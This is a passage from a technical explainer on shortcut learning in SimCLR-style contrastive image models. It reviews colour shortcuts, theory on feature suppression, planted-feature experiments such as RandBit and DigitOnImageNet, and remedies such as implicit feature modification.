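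They also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small pictures, with various crop sizes and probabilities of colour jitter. More frequent jitter brought different pictures of the same class closer together and pushed views of the same picture further apart, as the theory predicts. The settings with the smallest sum of these two distances gave the highest accuracy.

These results support the overlap explanation but don't rule out the shortcut, since both effects could be present. Separating them requires comparing tasks that can be solved using colour with tasks that can't, and some work before SimCLR offers such a comparison.

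### Colour shortcuts before SimCLR

Researchers had been finding colour shortcuts in self-supervised learning for years. Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict, from two patches of a photograph, which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. They hoped the task would require recognising objects and their parts. To stop the network from matching lines and textures that continue from one patch to the next, they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

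The network instead used chromatic aberration, which occurs because camera lenses bend light of different colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre relative to the red and blue parts. The green and magenta fringes in a patch therefore show where the patch was relative to the lens. Once the network has located both patches this way, it can easily work out their relative position.

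Doersch and colleagues confirmed this by training a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing colour differences along the green–magenta axis raised the error to 0.321, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. They also tried replacing two of the three colour channels in each patch with faint noise. The two remedies worked about equally well, scoring 45.7 and 46.3 on a test of locating objects in photographs.

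Colour fringes show where in a photograph a patch came from, whereas the colour histogram in SimCLR helps to show which photograph a crop came from. People would hardly think of using either clue, and the researchers had intended both tasks to require an understanding of objects.

*Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes the same problem with colour fringes in another task, where the network could use them to tell tiles of a picture from a shrunken copy of the whole. Training on greyscale pictures 67% of the time improved performance but didn't completely solve the problem. Removing colour altogether made the features less useful for other tasks. SimCLR also converts only some of its views to grey, but it does so independently for each view. The earlier method converted either all or none of the tiles and copies it compared, so their colours still matched.

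The closest precedents for the histogram shortcut come from methods that group pictures. *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise* (Bojanowski and Joulin, 2017) gave each picture a random list of numbers as its target and trained a network to produce it, while repeatedly swapping targets between pictures to improve the fit. Bojanowski and Joulin trained on grey edge maps made with a Sobel filter, to avoid "trivial solutions like clustering according to colors". To check that the filter didn't destroy anything essential, they also trained a supervised network on the edge maps. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 57.4%, so most of what that network needed to name objects was available without colour.

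In *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019) looked at what a trained network did with colour. Their method, DeeperCluster, alternates between grouping pictures by the network's features and training the network to predict each picture's group and how the picture has been rotated. This loop can reinforce a reliance on colour. If the features describe colour, the groups form by colour, and groups of similarly coloured pictures are easy to predict, so training does little to make the network learn anything else.

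For comparison, Caron and colleagues used RotNet, a network trained only to tell which way up a picture is, for which overall colour should be of little help. They took 3,000 groups and measured how far the colours of the pictures in each one departed from the group's average. DeeperCluster's groups were more uniform in colour than groups based on RotNet's features. They then trained both methods on Sobel-filtered pictures and tested the features on object classification, scored by mean average precision:

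| Method | Colour pictures | Sobel-filtered pictures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeeperCluster | 71.6 | 76.1 | 4.5 |
| RotNet | 69.8 | 70.4 | 0.6 |

Removing colour helped much more where colour could solve the training task, as the shortcut explanation predicts. If colour were only a distraction when naming objects, removing it should have helped both methods by similar amounts. The comparison is imperfect because DeeperCluster trained on 20 million pictures and RotNet on one million. DeeperCluster also has no positive pairs or contrastive loss. Still, Caron and colleagues, publishing a year earlier, provide better evidence that a network will rely on colour than the SimCLR paper does.

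### How much colour survives the full recipe

SimCLR's colour distortion doesn't remove colour from training. It makes colour an unreliable clue. The recipe's chances of jitter (0.8) and greyscale conversion (0.2) give the following mix of pairs:

| Pair | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both views in their original colours | (0.2 × 0.8)² | 2.6% |
| Both in colour, only one jittered | 0.8² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 20.5% |
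| Both in colour, both jittered | 0.8² × 0.8² | 41.0% |
| One in colour, one grey | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 32.0% |
| Both grey | 0.2² | 4.0% |

So both views still have colours in 64% of pairs. Jitter shifts hue by up to 72 degrees in either direction, and all shifts in that range are equally likely. Two jittered views of the same photograph therefore differ in hue by 48 degrees on average, compared with 90 for two hues picked at random. If only one view is jittered, the average is 36 degrees. A mostly red view is therefore still more likely to have a reddish or orange partner than a blue one.

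The jitter also turns all the hues in a view by the same angle, so the angles between them don't change. In the invented example, the beach's yellow and blue are opposite each other on the colour wheel, and so are the green and magenta they become after the shift. The forest's green and brown are only about 90 degrees apart. A network that measured the angle between the two main hues could therefore still match the beach crops, even though their histograms no longer agree. Conversion to grey removes this clue too, which may be one reason why it works so well without the jitter.

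Grey views still have a distribution of brightness. The jitter alters it by changing the brightness and contrast, but in 4% of pairs the program jitters neither view, and the two distributions then differ only because the crops differ.

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planckian Jitter* that the usual colour distortion damages the network's description of colour, which matters for recognising birds or food. They accept that without large colour changes a network could match views purely by colour. Their alternative changes colours only as natural changes in lighting would, from reddish to bluish. They expected this to weaken the features for shape and texture, since the network could again use colour for some of its matching. They found that combining features from the two kinds of training improved accuracy by over 5% on several classification tasks, which suggests that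 each kind produces some useful features that the other does not.

Some evidence suggests that networks trained with the usual distortion still group pictures by colour. Zhuang (2023), in *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning*, trained SimCLR, MoCo and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 and found 265 test pictures that all three misclassified in the same way but a supervised network classified correctly. For example, all three labelled a brown aeroplane as a horse. Zhuang then used the earth mover's distance to compare the hue histogram of each of these pictures with those of its four nearest neighbours in the representation. This distance measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It averaged 28.6 for SimCLR and 33.2 for the supervised network, so SimCLR's neighbours were closer in colour.

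The choice of pictures favours this result, because it includes only cases where the supervised network succeeded and the others failed. The whole test set provides slight evidence for the opposite, since converting the pictures to grey lowered the accuracy of SimCLR's classifier by 4.4 points and that of the supervised network by 5.4. Zhuang didn't train any of the networks with cropping alone, which is the case the conjecture is about.

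## Does the loss reward learning more than the easiest shared feature?

The loss rewards learning more than the easiest shared feature only while the features already learned leave some pairs hard to match. If colour alone were enough to match nearly every pair, a network would gain very little by learning anything else. An encoder that ignores the objects in a picture could then reach as low a loss as one that represents them, and the kind that training produces would depend on the network and the optimiser.

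### How the pull towards the partner fades

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the slope of the loss determines how much the network changes. Write $s_+$ for a view's similarity to its partner and $s_k$ for its similarity to negative $k$. Let $p$ and $p_k$ be the probabilities that the loss formula gives to the partner and to that negative. Differentiating the formula gives

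$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

The loss falls as $s_+$ rises and as each $s_k$ falls, so training pulls the partner closer and pushes the negatives away. The probabilities add up to 1, so the pushes add up to $(1-p)/\tau$. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that this equals the strength of the pull. The pull and the total push are both close to 0 when $p$ is close to 1.

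The earlier toy batch of four photographs shows how quickly this happens. The temperature is again 0.1 and the partner's similarity is 0.9. The last row gives the corresponding figures for SimCLR's default batch.

| Candidates | Negatives' similarities | $p$ | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all at 0.9, like the partner's | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 7 | six at 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 7 | five at 0.1, one at 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
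| 8,191 | 8,190 at 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Once the network has separated all six negatives from the anchor, the pull between the positive pair is more than 400 times weaker than at the start. If one negative still has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, the pull is about 130 times stronger than when all six are separated, and that negative receives 99.5% of the total push away from the anchor.

Suppose the network has so far learned only about colour. The view shows a spaniel on a lawn, and the negative at 0.8 is a snooker table. The loss pulls the spaniel's other view closer and pushes the snooker table away almost equally hard. A change to the weights that moves both in the same way barely lowers the loss, because the two effects cancel. Since the colours hardly differ, the network can lower the loss much only by responding to some other difference between the pictures. The pressure to learn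 new features therefore comes mainly from pictures that look alike in the features the network already uses.

Some of SimCLR's results fit this account. Chen and colleagues compared NT-Xent with a logistic loss and a margin loss, neither of which weights negatives by their relative hardness. The two losses reached 51.6% and 50.9% in linear evaluation, against 63.9% for NT-Xent. When the researchers computed the two losses only on the closest negatives that were still further away than the partner, the scores rose to 57.9% and 57.5%. Hard negatives clearly help, but the comparison doesn't show which features they helped the network learn.

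*Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (Yeh, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this fading by removing the partner's term from the denominator of the loss, which removes the factor $1-p$ from every part of the gradient. After 200 passes over ImageNet, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 56.8% to 61.5% with batches of 32 photographs, from 61.8% to 65.9% with 256, and from 65.1% to 66.1% with 1,024. The benefit should shrink as batches grow, because $p is usually lower with more negatives, so the factor $1-p$ weakens the gradient less.

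At SimCLR's default batch size, the factor $1-p$ alone probably doesn't stop learning. It would still be 0.27 even if every partner had a similarity of 1 and every negative a similarity of 0. Most of the remaining force would achieve nothing, since thousands of pictures can't all move much further from one another. Learning would stop because the pulls and pushes balance, so the question is which kinds of encoder can reach that balance.

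Look-alikes also have a drawback, because the picture most similar to a spaniel may be another spaniel, and the loss pushes it away just as hard. Wang and Liu found that lower temperatures spread pictures more evenly but also drove pictures of the same class apart. In the limit where only the nearest negative counts, their network learned nothing useful.

### Different encoders with the same loss

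If we swap a trained encoder's outputs for a spaniel and a teapot, along with those for all their views, the total loss stays the same because the formula still contains the same similarities, only attached to different pictures. But the output for the teapot is now among those for dogs. Wang and Liu use a swap of this kind to show that the loss contains no information about which pictures belong together.

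Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove something stronger about whole features. In their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. It distinguishes the feature if pictures with different values never share an output. Their Proposition 1 rests on these assumptions:

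- Each picture comes from several independent features, and different feature values always give different pictures.
- Each feature is spread evenly over a sphere with the same number of dimensions as the encoder's output.
- No augmentation can turn two different pictures into the same view.
- The number of negatives is infinite, and the encoder can be any function at all.

Under these conditions, for any feature you choose, one encoder suppresses it and another distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss.

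The proof is short. With infinitely many negatives, and leaving out constants, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $x^+$ is the partner of $x$ and $x^-$ is a negative. The left-hand term is zero when both views of every picture get the same output. The right-hand term is lowest when the outputs cover the sphere evenly. Now take an encoder that works out one feature, such as colour, and outputs only that. Both views get the same output, and the outputs cover the sphere evenly because the feature does. The encoder is therefore optimal, although it has thrown away shape, texture and everything else. An encoder that outputs only shape is optimal for the same reason, and it has thrown away colour.

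This holds for any augmentation that meets the assumptions, including colour distortion. As long as no other picture could have produced a given view, an unlimited encoder can recover and output the picture's original colours. Conversion to grey would break this assumption for two pictures that differ only in hue, but real photographs hardly ever come in such pairs. In this idealised setting, colour distortion therefore doesn't rule out encoders that rely on colour. If it prevents the shortcut in practice, it must be by making such encoders harder for a real network to learn.

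The proposition also requires that each feature alone be enough to tell all pictures apart. If pictures came in only ten equally common colours, about 819 of the 8,190 negatives would tie with the partner, so an encoder that represented only colour could give the partner a probability of no more than about 1/820. Its loss would be at least about 6.7, compared with 9.0 for guessing, and $1-p$ would stay close to 1, so the loss would strongly reward learning something else. Whether it does so for photographs depends on how well their colours identify them, which seems not to have been measured.

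The result is also harder to apply to SimCLR because it concerns $z$, the output on which the loss acts, whereas users keep $h$. Chen and colleagues added rotation to the augmentations, then trained small networks to predict which of four rotations had been applied to a picture. The networks were right 25.6% of the time from $z$, hardly better than chance, but 67.6% of the time from $h$. A feature can therefore disappear from $z$ while $h$ still contains much of it.

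*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as suppressed if no weighted sum of the numbers in the representation reproduces it exactly. This definition is closer to what linear evaluation measures. The representation may still contain a suppressed feature, in a form that a linear classifier can't fully use. Almost any practical encoder would suppress something by this standard, so the size of the error in reproducing a feature matters more than whether there is any error.

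### Why harder negatives can replace one feature with another

Showing the network more look-alikes to increase the pressure to learn more can backfire. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 keeps the assumptions above but restricts every comparison to pictures that share certain features. For example, each view of a mostly green picture might be compared only with other mostly green pictures, and each view of a blue one only with other blue ones. Any encoder that reaches the lowest loss then suppresses the shared features completely.

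The best arrangement spreads the pictures in each group, green and blue, evenly over the whole sphere, so you can't tell from an output's position which group it came from. Colour no longer helps with any comparison, and keeping the groups apart would waste space that the encoder could use to separate pictures within each group.

Real batches mix easy and hard negatives, so the effect should be weaker. But Robinson and colleagues found such a trade-off in experiments with artificial images: making the task harder improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. They proposed a training method that alters the encoder's outputs to remove whatever currently separates the partner from the negatives. It then trains on the original and altered outputs together, to encourage the network to learn new features while keeping the old ones.

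Harder negatives also can't make up for information that the positive pairs don't share. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) describes contrastive training on records of households' behaviour over time. The representations got worse as the records grew longer, even when the negatives were the most similar stretches from other households or came from a larger pool. In longer records, the two members of a positive pair more often came from periods when the household behaved differently, so they had less in common to learn from.

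### What selects among the solutions

If several encoders reach the same loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent (the usual training method, which reduces the loss in small steps) to find simple solutions. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) worked out what this bias would imply in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

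In their model, a picture is a list of numbers built from a few features, each with two possible values. One feature gives the class, such as dog or cat, and another gives a subclass, such as fluffy or smooth. Each picture also has one irrelevant feature, such as a background of grass or forest, and some noise. The augmentations change only the noise. The encoder is linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The loss rewards a large product between the outputs for two views of the same picture and penalises large squared products between the outputs for randomly chosen views. This loss is a common substitute for InfoNCE in theoretical work.

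Their Theorem 5.1 covers encoders with too few outputs to represent every feature. It measures a feature's strength by its variance across pictures. If the class feature isn't among the strongest features that fit in the outputs, then with high probability some encoder with the lowest possible loss captures it, but the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights ignores it entirely.

An invented example shows why. The average content that all pictures share takes up a place too, with a strength of 1:

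| Feature | Strength | Squared weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average content | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fluffy or smooth | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Grass or forest | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Dog or cat | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Sofa or carpet | 0.50 | 2.00 |

To reach the lowest loss, the encoder must give every feature it uses the same size in its output. Weaker features need larger weights to reach that size. Ignoring noise, the squared weight for a feature is 1 divided by its strength. An encoder with three outputs can represent three rows of the table. Using dog-or-cat as the third gives the same loss as using grass-or-forest, but raises the total squared weight from 3.62 to 3.80. The encoder with the smallest total therefore learns the background and cannot tell dogs from cats. With a fourth output, it would learn both features.

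Theorem 5.4 describes a case where more outputs don't help. The irrelevant features are so varied that each picture has its own, and the augmentations leave them intact while slightly disturbing the class feature. The smallest-weight encoder then ignores the class feature however many outputs it has. This case is closer to SimCLR with cropping alone, since crops tend to preserve a photograph's colours better than its objects. Xue and colleagues conclude that augmentations should disrupt irrelevant features that make pictures easy to tell apart, and mention colour distortion as a case where this matters.

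It is uncertain how much this explains about a ResNet-50. The theorems concern the encoder with the smallest weights, so they apply to training only if training finds that encoder. In simulations of the linear model, gradient descent behaved as predicted, and the class feature faded once an irrelevant feature became stronger. For networks with more layers, Xue and colleagues cite conflicting research on whether gradient descent favours small weights or some other kind of simplicity. Wu and colleagues note that existing guarantees about which features survive depend on specific assumptions about the data, the model and the optimisation.

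Feature strength also means something different in a deep network. In the linear model, the feature with the largest variance is the easiest to use. A convolutional network may learn a faint texture more readily than a bold outline, because its architecture makes textures easy to compute. The theory therefore offers a plausible mechanism, but it can't predict that SimCLR will rely on colour rather than another shared feature.

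When Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss that used labels for broad categories, its accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the training data and then fell. The network had learned distinctions that the loss didn't require and later lost them. So a network can evidently learn more than an easy feature, and a feature that appears early in training may not last. SimCLR uses no labels, so it may behave differently.

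Suppression has another possible explanation besides simplicity bias. Xue and colleagues describe earlier work that attributes it to poor local minima, where training gets stuck before it reaches the lowest loss. Robinson and colleagues show that suppression can occur without such a failure, but their result doesn't rule one out in a real training run.

### Better matching with worse features

This matters in practice because lower loss doesn't always mean better features. Chen and colleagues found a counterexample when they tested NT-Xent's settings. They varied the temperature and tried replacing cosine similarity with a plain dot product, which doesn't rescale the outputs to length 1. Matching accuracy is how often the network picked the right partner when the candidates came from 4,096 examples.

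| Similarity measure | Temperature | Matching accuracy (%) | Linear evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.05 | 90.5 | 59.7 |
| Cosine | 0.1 | 87.8 | 64.4 |
| Cosine | 0.5 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| Cosine | 1 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Dot product | 10 | 91.7 | 57.2 |
| Dot product | 100 | 92.1 | 57.0 |

The network that matched views most accurately, at 92.1%, had the least useful representation, with 57.0% accuracy in linear evaluation, while the network with the most useful representation, at 64.4%, matched only 87.8% of views correctly. With cosine similarity, though, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 improved both scores. Lowering it further to 0.05 raised matching accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered linear evaluation accuracy by 4.7 points.

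All six networks trained with the same augmentations, so the table gives no direct evidence about colour. Each row also uses a different version of the loss, and the settings may affect the features in ways unrelated to shortcuts. In Wang and Liu's results, for example, a very low temperature separates pictures of the same class. The cropping experiments are more relevant to shortcuts, because the loss stayed the same and the features were worse when the matching task was easier. Together, the two sets of results show that matching accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has learned to recognise anything.

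Chen and colleagues also describe a way to match views without using the pictures' content. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using their mean and variance over a group of images. When many processors share the training, each normally computes these statistics from its own images. Both views of a photograph were on the same processor, so traces of its statistics in the outputs could help the network match them. With 4,096 photographs divided among 128 processors, knowing the right processor would cut the candidate views from 8,191 to 63. The SimCLR team prevented this by pooling the statistics across all processors. They didn't report how much this information helped a network, but they warned that it could improve matching without improving the representation.

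### What "cheapest" means

Researchers often describe shortcuts in terms of cost. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio, puts the common view this way: a model uses whichever feature minimises the loss "most cheaply". That phrase covers three different properties:

- **Information** is how finely the feature divides up the pictures.
- **Reliability** is how consistently the two views of a picture agree on it.
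- **Ease of learning** is how little training a particular network needs before it can compute the feature.

How much a feature can lower the loss depends on how much information it carries and how reliably it agrees between views. With many negatives, an encoder that uses only this feature can lower the loss, compared with guessing, by at most about $I(c_1;c_2)$, the mutual information between the feature's values $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the two views. For ten equally common colours that always agree between views, this maximum is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If an augmentation replaces the colour in one view with a random one in half of all pairs, the maximum reduction falls by almost three-quarters, to 0.63, even though the pictures still come in ten colours.

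This calculation leaves out how easy each feature is to learn, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Robinson and colleagues found that in their artificial images, a linear classifier could already read colour quite accurately from the output of an untrained encoder, while shape was harder to read. A network can therefore start using colour almost at once, even if shape would eventually reduce the loss as much.

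The possible remedies work in different ways. Colour distortion makes colour less reliable, while using negatives with similar colours makes it less informative within each comparison. In Xue and colleagues' model, adding outputs leaves all three properties of colour unchanged but makes room for other features alongside colour.

An encoder that perfectly encoded each image's ImageNet class, and nothing else, would still have a contrastive loss of about 2.2, because about eight negatives in a default batch would share a given view's class. To lower the loss further, it would have to learn features that distinguish images within a class. If two photographs both show spaniels, the colour of the lawn may distinguish them better than anything about the dogs.

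## What happens when an easy feature is planted in the images?

When researchers plant an easy feature that both views of a picture share, SimCLR tends to learn that feature and neglect the rest of the picture. In the harshest tests, it learns nothing useful about the picture. Networks trained with labels on similar pictures still recognise the objects, so the planted feature does not hide them.

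With a planted feature, unlike natural colour, the experimenter decides how much information it holds and can increase it step by step.

### A random number in extra channels

Ting Chen, the first author of the SimCLR paper, and two Google colleagues designed three tests of this kind for *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2021). The most extreme, RandBit, adds extra channels to each picture's usual red, green and blue. These channels encode a random number drawn for that picture, with one channel for each binary digit, or bit. Every pixel in an added channel has the same value, 0 or 1. The augmentations alter only the three colour channels, so both views of a picture keep the same number, which is unrelated to what the picture shows.

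A few bits go a long way. In a batch of 1,024 pictures, the number alone narrows down the candidates like this:

| Bits | Possible numbers | Other pictures with the same number, on average | Chance that no other picture has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,023 | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 37% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 | 97% |

Linear evaluation accuracy fell quickly as the number of planted bits increased on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the appendix to *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* reports that fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. Neither other forms of the contrastive loss nor MoCo's stock of extra negatives from earlier batches prevented this. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave worse features when there were no planted bits.

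Larger batches didn't help either. As the table shows, each extra bit halves the number of pictures in a batch that share a number. Doubling the batch restores that number, so going from 128 to 1,024 pictures offsets only three extra bits.

Chen, Luo and Li checked this scaling separately. They trained a network on images made only of binary channels, using only the part of the loss that spreads the outputs apart. That part stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit needed roughly twice the batch size. At that rate, 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion. Because the experiment left out the pull between positive pairs, it shows when a batch is too small for the loss to reward finer detail, but not that a huge batch would bring back the lost features.

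### Digits pasted onto photographs

The second test, DigitOnImageNet, puts the planted feature in the picture, whereas RandBit puts it in extra channels unlike anything in a real photograph. Chen, Luo and Li paired each ImageNet photograph with a handwritten digit from MNIST and pasted the digit in nine fixed places, so that most crops would contain at least part of a copy. They then applied SimCLR's usual augmentations, including colour distortion.

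The number of different handwritten digits ranged from one for the whole dataset to all 60,000 in MNIST's training set, with two different handwritten 7s counted separately. If every photograph has the same digit, the digit doesn't help match views. With 60,000 digits, about 21 photographs share each one, and in a batch of 1,024 the digit would nearly always identify the right photograph.

As the number of different digits grew, the network's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet's labels on the same pictures was barely affected by the number of different digits, so the objects were still recognisable. Since the pictures are equally cluttered whether their digits are drawn from a set of one or of thousands,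 the damage must come from the information that the digits provide for matching.

SimCLR's full recipe was in use throughout. Colour distortion evidently doesn't protect a network against shortcuts that have nothing to do with colour.

### A large digit next to a small one

In the third test, MultiDigits, both features are of the same kind. Each picture has two MNIST digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One is always 20 pixels wide, and the other is between 20 and 80. Chen, Luo and Li trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of the ResNet-50, using random cropping. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise a small digit shown alone:

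| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained with labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 70 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 99.1 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit falls from almost perfect to hardly better than an untrained network's, with most of the drop between widths of 50 and 60. Accuracy on the larger digit never falls below 97.7% at either temperature.

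Crowding isn't the cause, because in another experiment with digits of equal size, SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas and was still at least 96.4% with sixteen. Digit size may matter because a large digit probably produces a stronger signal in the network and because it is more likely to appear in both crops. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

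### Colour against shape and texture

Colour is the planted feature most similar to SimCLR's colour-histogram shortcut. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen created the Trifeature dataset, which contains 100,000 artificial images, each showing one object. The object's colour, shape and texture each have ten possible values and vary independently, so its colour can't be used to predict its shape. Its position and rotation are random.

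Robinson and colleagues trained 33 ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature with SimCLR. They left out colour jitter and greyscale conversion to avoid corrupting the colours, so the experiment was close to SimCLR with cropping alone. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss tended to be better at predicting colour and worse at predicting shape and texture.

Seven encoders trained on STL-digits showed the same pattern. Each image in this dataset is a photograph of one of ten kinds of object, with copies of an MNIST digit pasted on it in a three-by-three grid. Encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse.

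These correlations show that the loss is a poor guide for choosing between encoders, but they don't show that training one encoder for longer makes it worse at representing shape. The Trifeature encoders differed in their temperature or in how much weight they gave to hard negatives, and Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. That probably put encoders trained at a low temperature at a disadvantage, and those encoders also represented shape better.

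Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) later ran similar tests in *Learning the Unlearned*. One of their datasets, CIFAR-MNIST, adds a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 picture as a fourth channel. The figures are linear evaluation accuracies, and guessing would score 10% in every row.

| Feature | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 object | 10 | 77 |
| MNIST digit | 99 | 98 |
| Trifeature shape | 44 | 85 |
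| Trifeature texture | 92 | 99 |
| Trifeature colour | 100 | 100 |

MoCo v2 is also a contrastive method, but it did far better on the neglected features. The severity of the problem therefore depends on more than the general form of the loss, though the comparison doesn't show which difference between the two methods was responsible.

SimCLR scored only 44% on shape, even though colour and texture are far from enough to identify a Trifeature picture. Together they have 100 combinations, so in a batch of 512 about five other pictures would match on both. Learning shape as well could therefore have lowered the network's loss, by an amount that depends on the temperature.

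### How temperature and hard negatives trade one feature for another

A simplified calculation for Trifeature shows why. Suppose an encoder gives the same output to all pictures that agree on the features it uses, and outputs at right angles to pictures that don't. With a batch of 512 pictures, its average loss would be roughly:

| Features used | Loss at temperature 0.5 | Loss at temperature 0.05 |
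|---|---|---|
| None | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Colour | 5.43 | 4.63 |
| Colour and texture | 5.00 | 2.32 |
| Colour, texture and shape | 4.94 | 0.49 |

When an encoder that already uses colour and texture also starts using shape, its loss falls by only 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, but by 1.83 at 0.05. The higher temperature leaves so much weight on the hundreds of dissimilar pictures that separating the last few similar ones barely lowers the loss.

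Robinson and colleagues found the expected pattern. Encoders trained at high temperatures represented colour well and the other features badly. Those trained at low temperatures represented shape and texture better but colour worse. The researchers also found the same trade-off when they kept the temperature fixed and used a sampling method that favours negatives similar to the view being compared.

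The paper's Proposition 2 offers a possible reason for the worse colour results in the table. Low temperatures and hard negatives push training part of the way towards comparing only pictures of the same colour, which colour can't help tell apart.

On STL-digits, too, harder negatives improved the recognition of objects and worsened the recognition of digits. When the matching task was too easy, training removed information about the objects, and a linear classifier recognised them less well from the trained network than from the untrained one.

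The trade-off is sometimes small. In MultiDigits, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5% when the other digit was 60 pixels wide, while accuracy on the larger digit fell by about one point. But no single temperature is right for every set of features, and someone training on unlabelled photographs may not know which features the network is missing.

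### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted the network to learn new features without losing the old ones. Their method, implicit feature modification, alters the encoder's outputs during training. For a view with output $v$, it works as follows:

1. Compute the outputs of the partner and the negatives as usual.
2. Move the partner's output a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from $v$, and move each negative's output the same distance towards $v$. No other shifts of this size raise the loss more.
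3. Compute the loss again with the altered outputs.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

The second step lowers the partner's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raises every negative's by $\varepsilon$. In the earlier notation, the altered loss is therefore

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \ln\left(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_k e^{(s_k - s_+)/\tau}\right)$$

which is the same as counting every negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. With $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, that is about 7.4 times. In the toy batch of four photographs, where the network had as good as solved the task, the pull towards the partner becomes about seven times stronger.

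As the formula shows, the method is less selective than its name suggests. It makes the existing solution count for less, which gives the network a reason to widen the gap, possibly by using another feature. But the formula doesn't target a particular feature, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no immediate way to tell which features the alteration removes. The average still includes the ordinary loss to preserve the features the network already uses.

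On Trifeature, the method improved accuracy for colour, shape and texture simultaneously at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it slightly improved accuracy on the neglected objects without reducing accuracy on the digits. The gains on ordinary photographs were also small. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, MoCo v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. On lung scans, the features explained more of the variation in one measure of breathing (0.615, up from 0.566), but some other gains were not statistically significant.

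The photograph tests used the standard augmentations, so they show what the method adds to colour distortion but not whether the method could replace it. Robinson and colleagues also say the method isn't suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, because it acts on the encoder's outputs.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They trained networks to match pictures with captions, adding a meaningless identifier to each picture and the same one to its caption. Both CLIP, a large network they trained further, and VSE++, a smaller one they trained from scratch, came to rely mainly on the identifiers. Implicit feature modification improved the matching of ordinary pictures and captions, but not to the level of networks trained without the identifiers. A second remedy, which adds a decoding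 task to the training, also fell short of that level.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the trade-off between features by training several encoders in turn. They cluster the pictures by the first encoder's outputs, then train the next encoder using only negatives from the same cluster as the picture being compared. If the first encoder learned colour, the second has to distinguish pictures of similar colour. The second can lose colour information without harm because the final representation joins the outputs of all the encoders. The method assumes that the clusters reflect the features already learned. It also multiplies the compute needed for training, and the clusters must stay large enough to fill a batch.

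### Asking for more than a match

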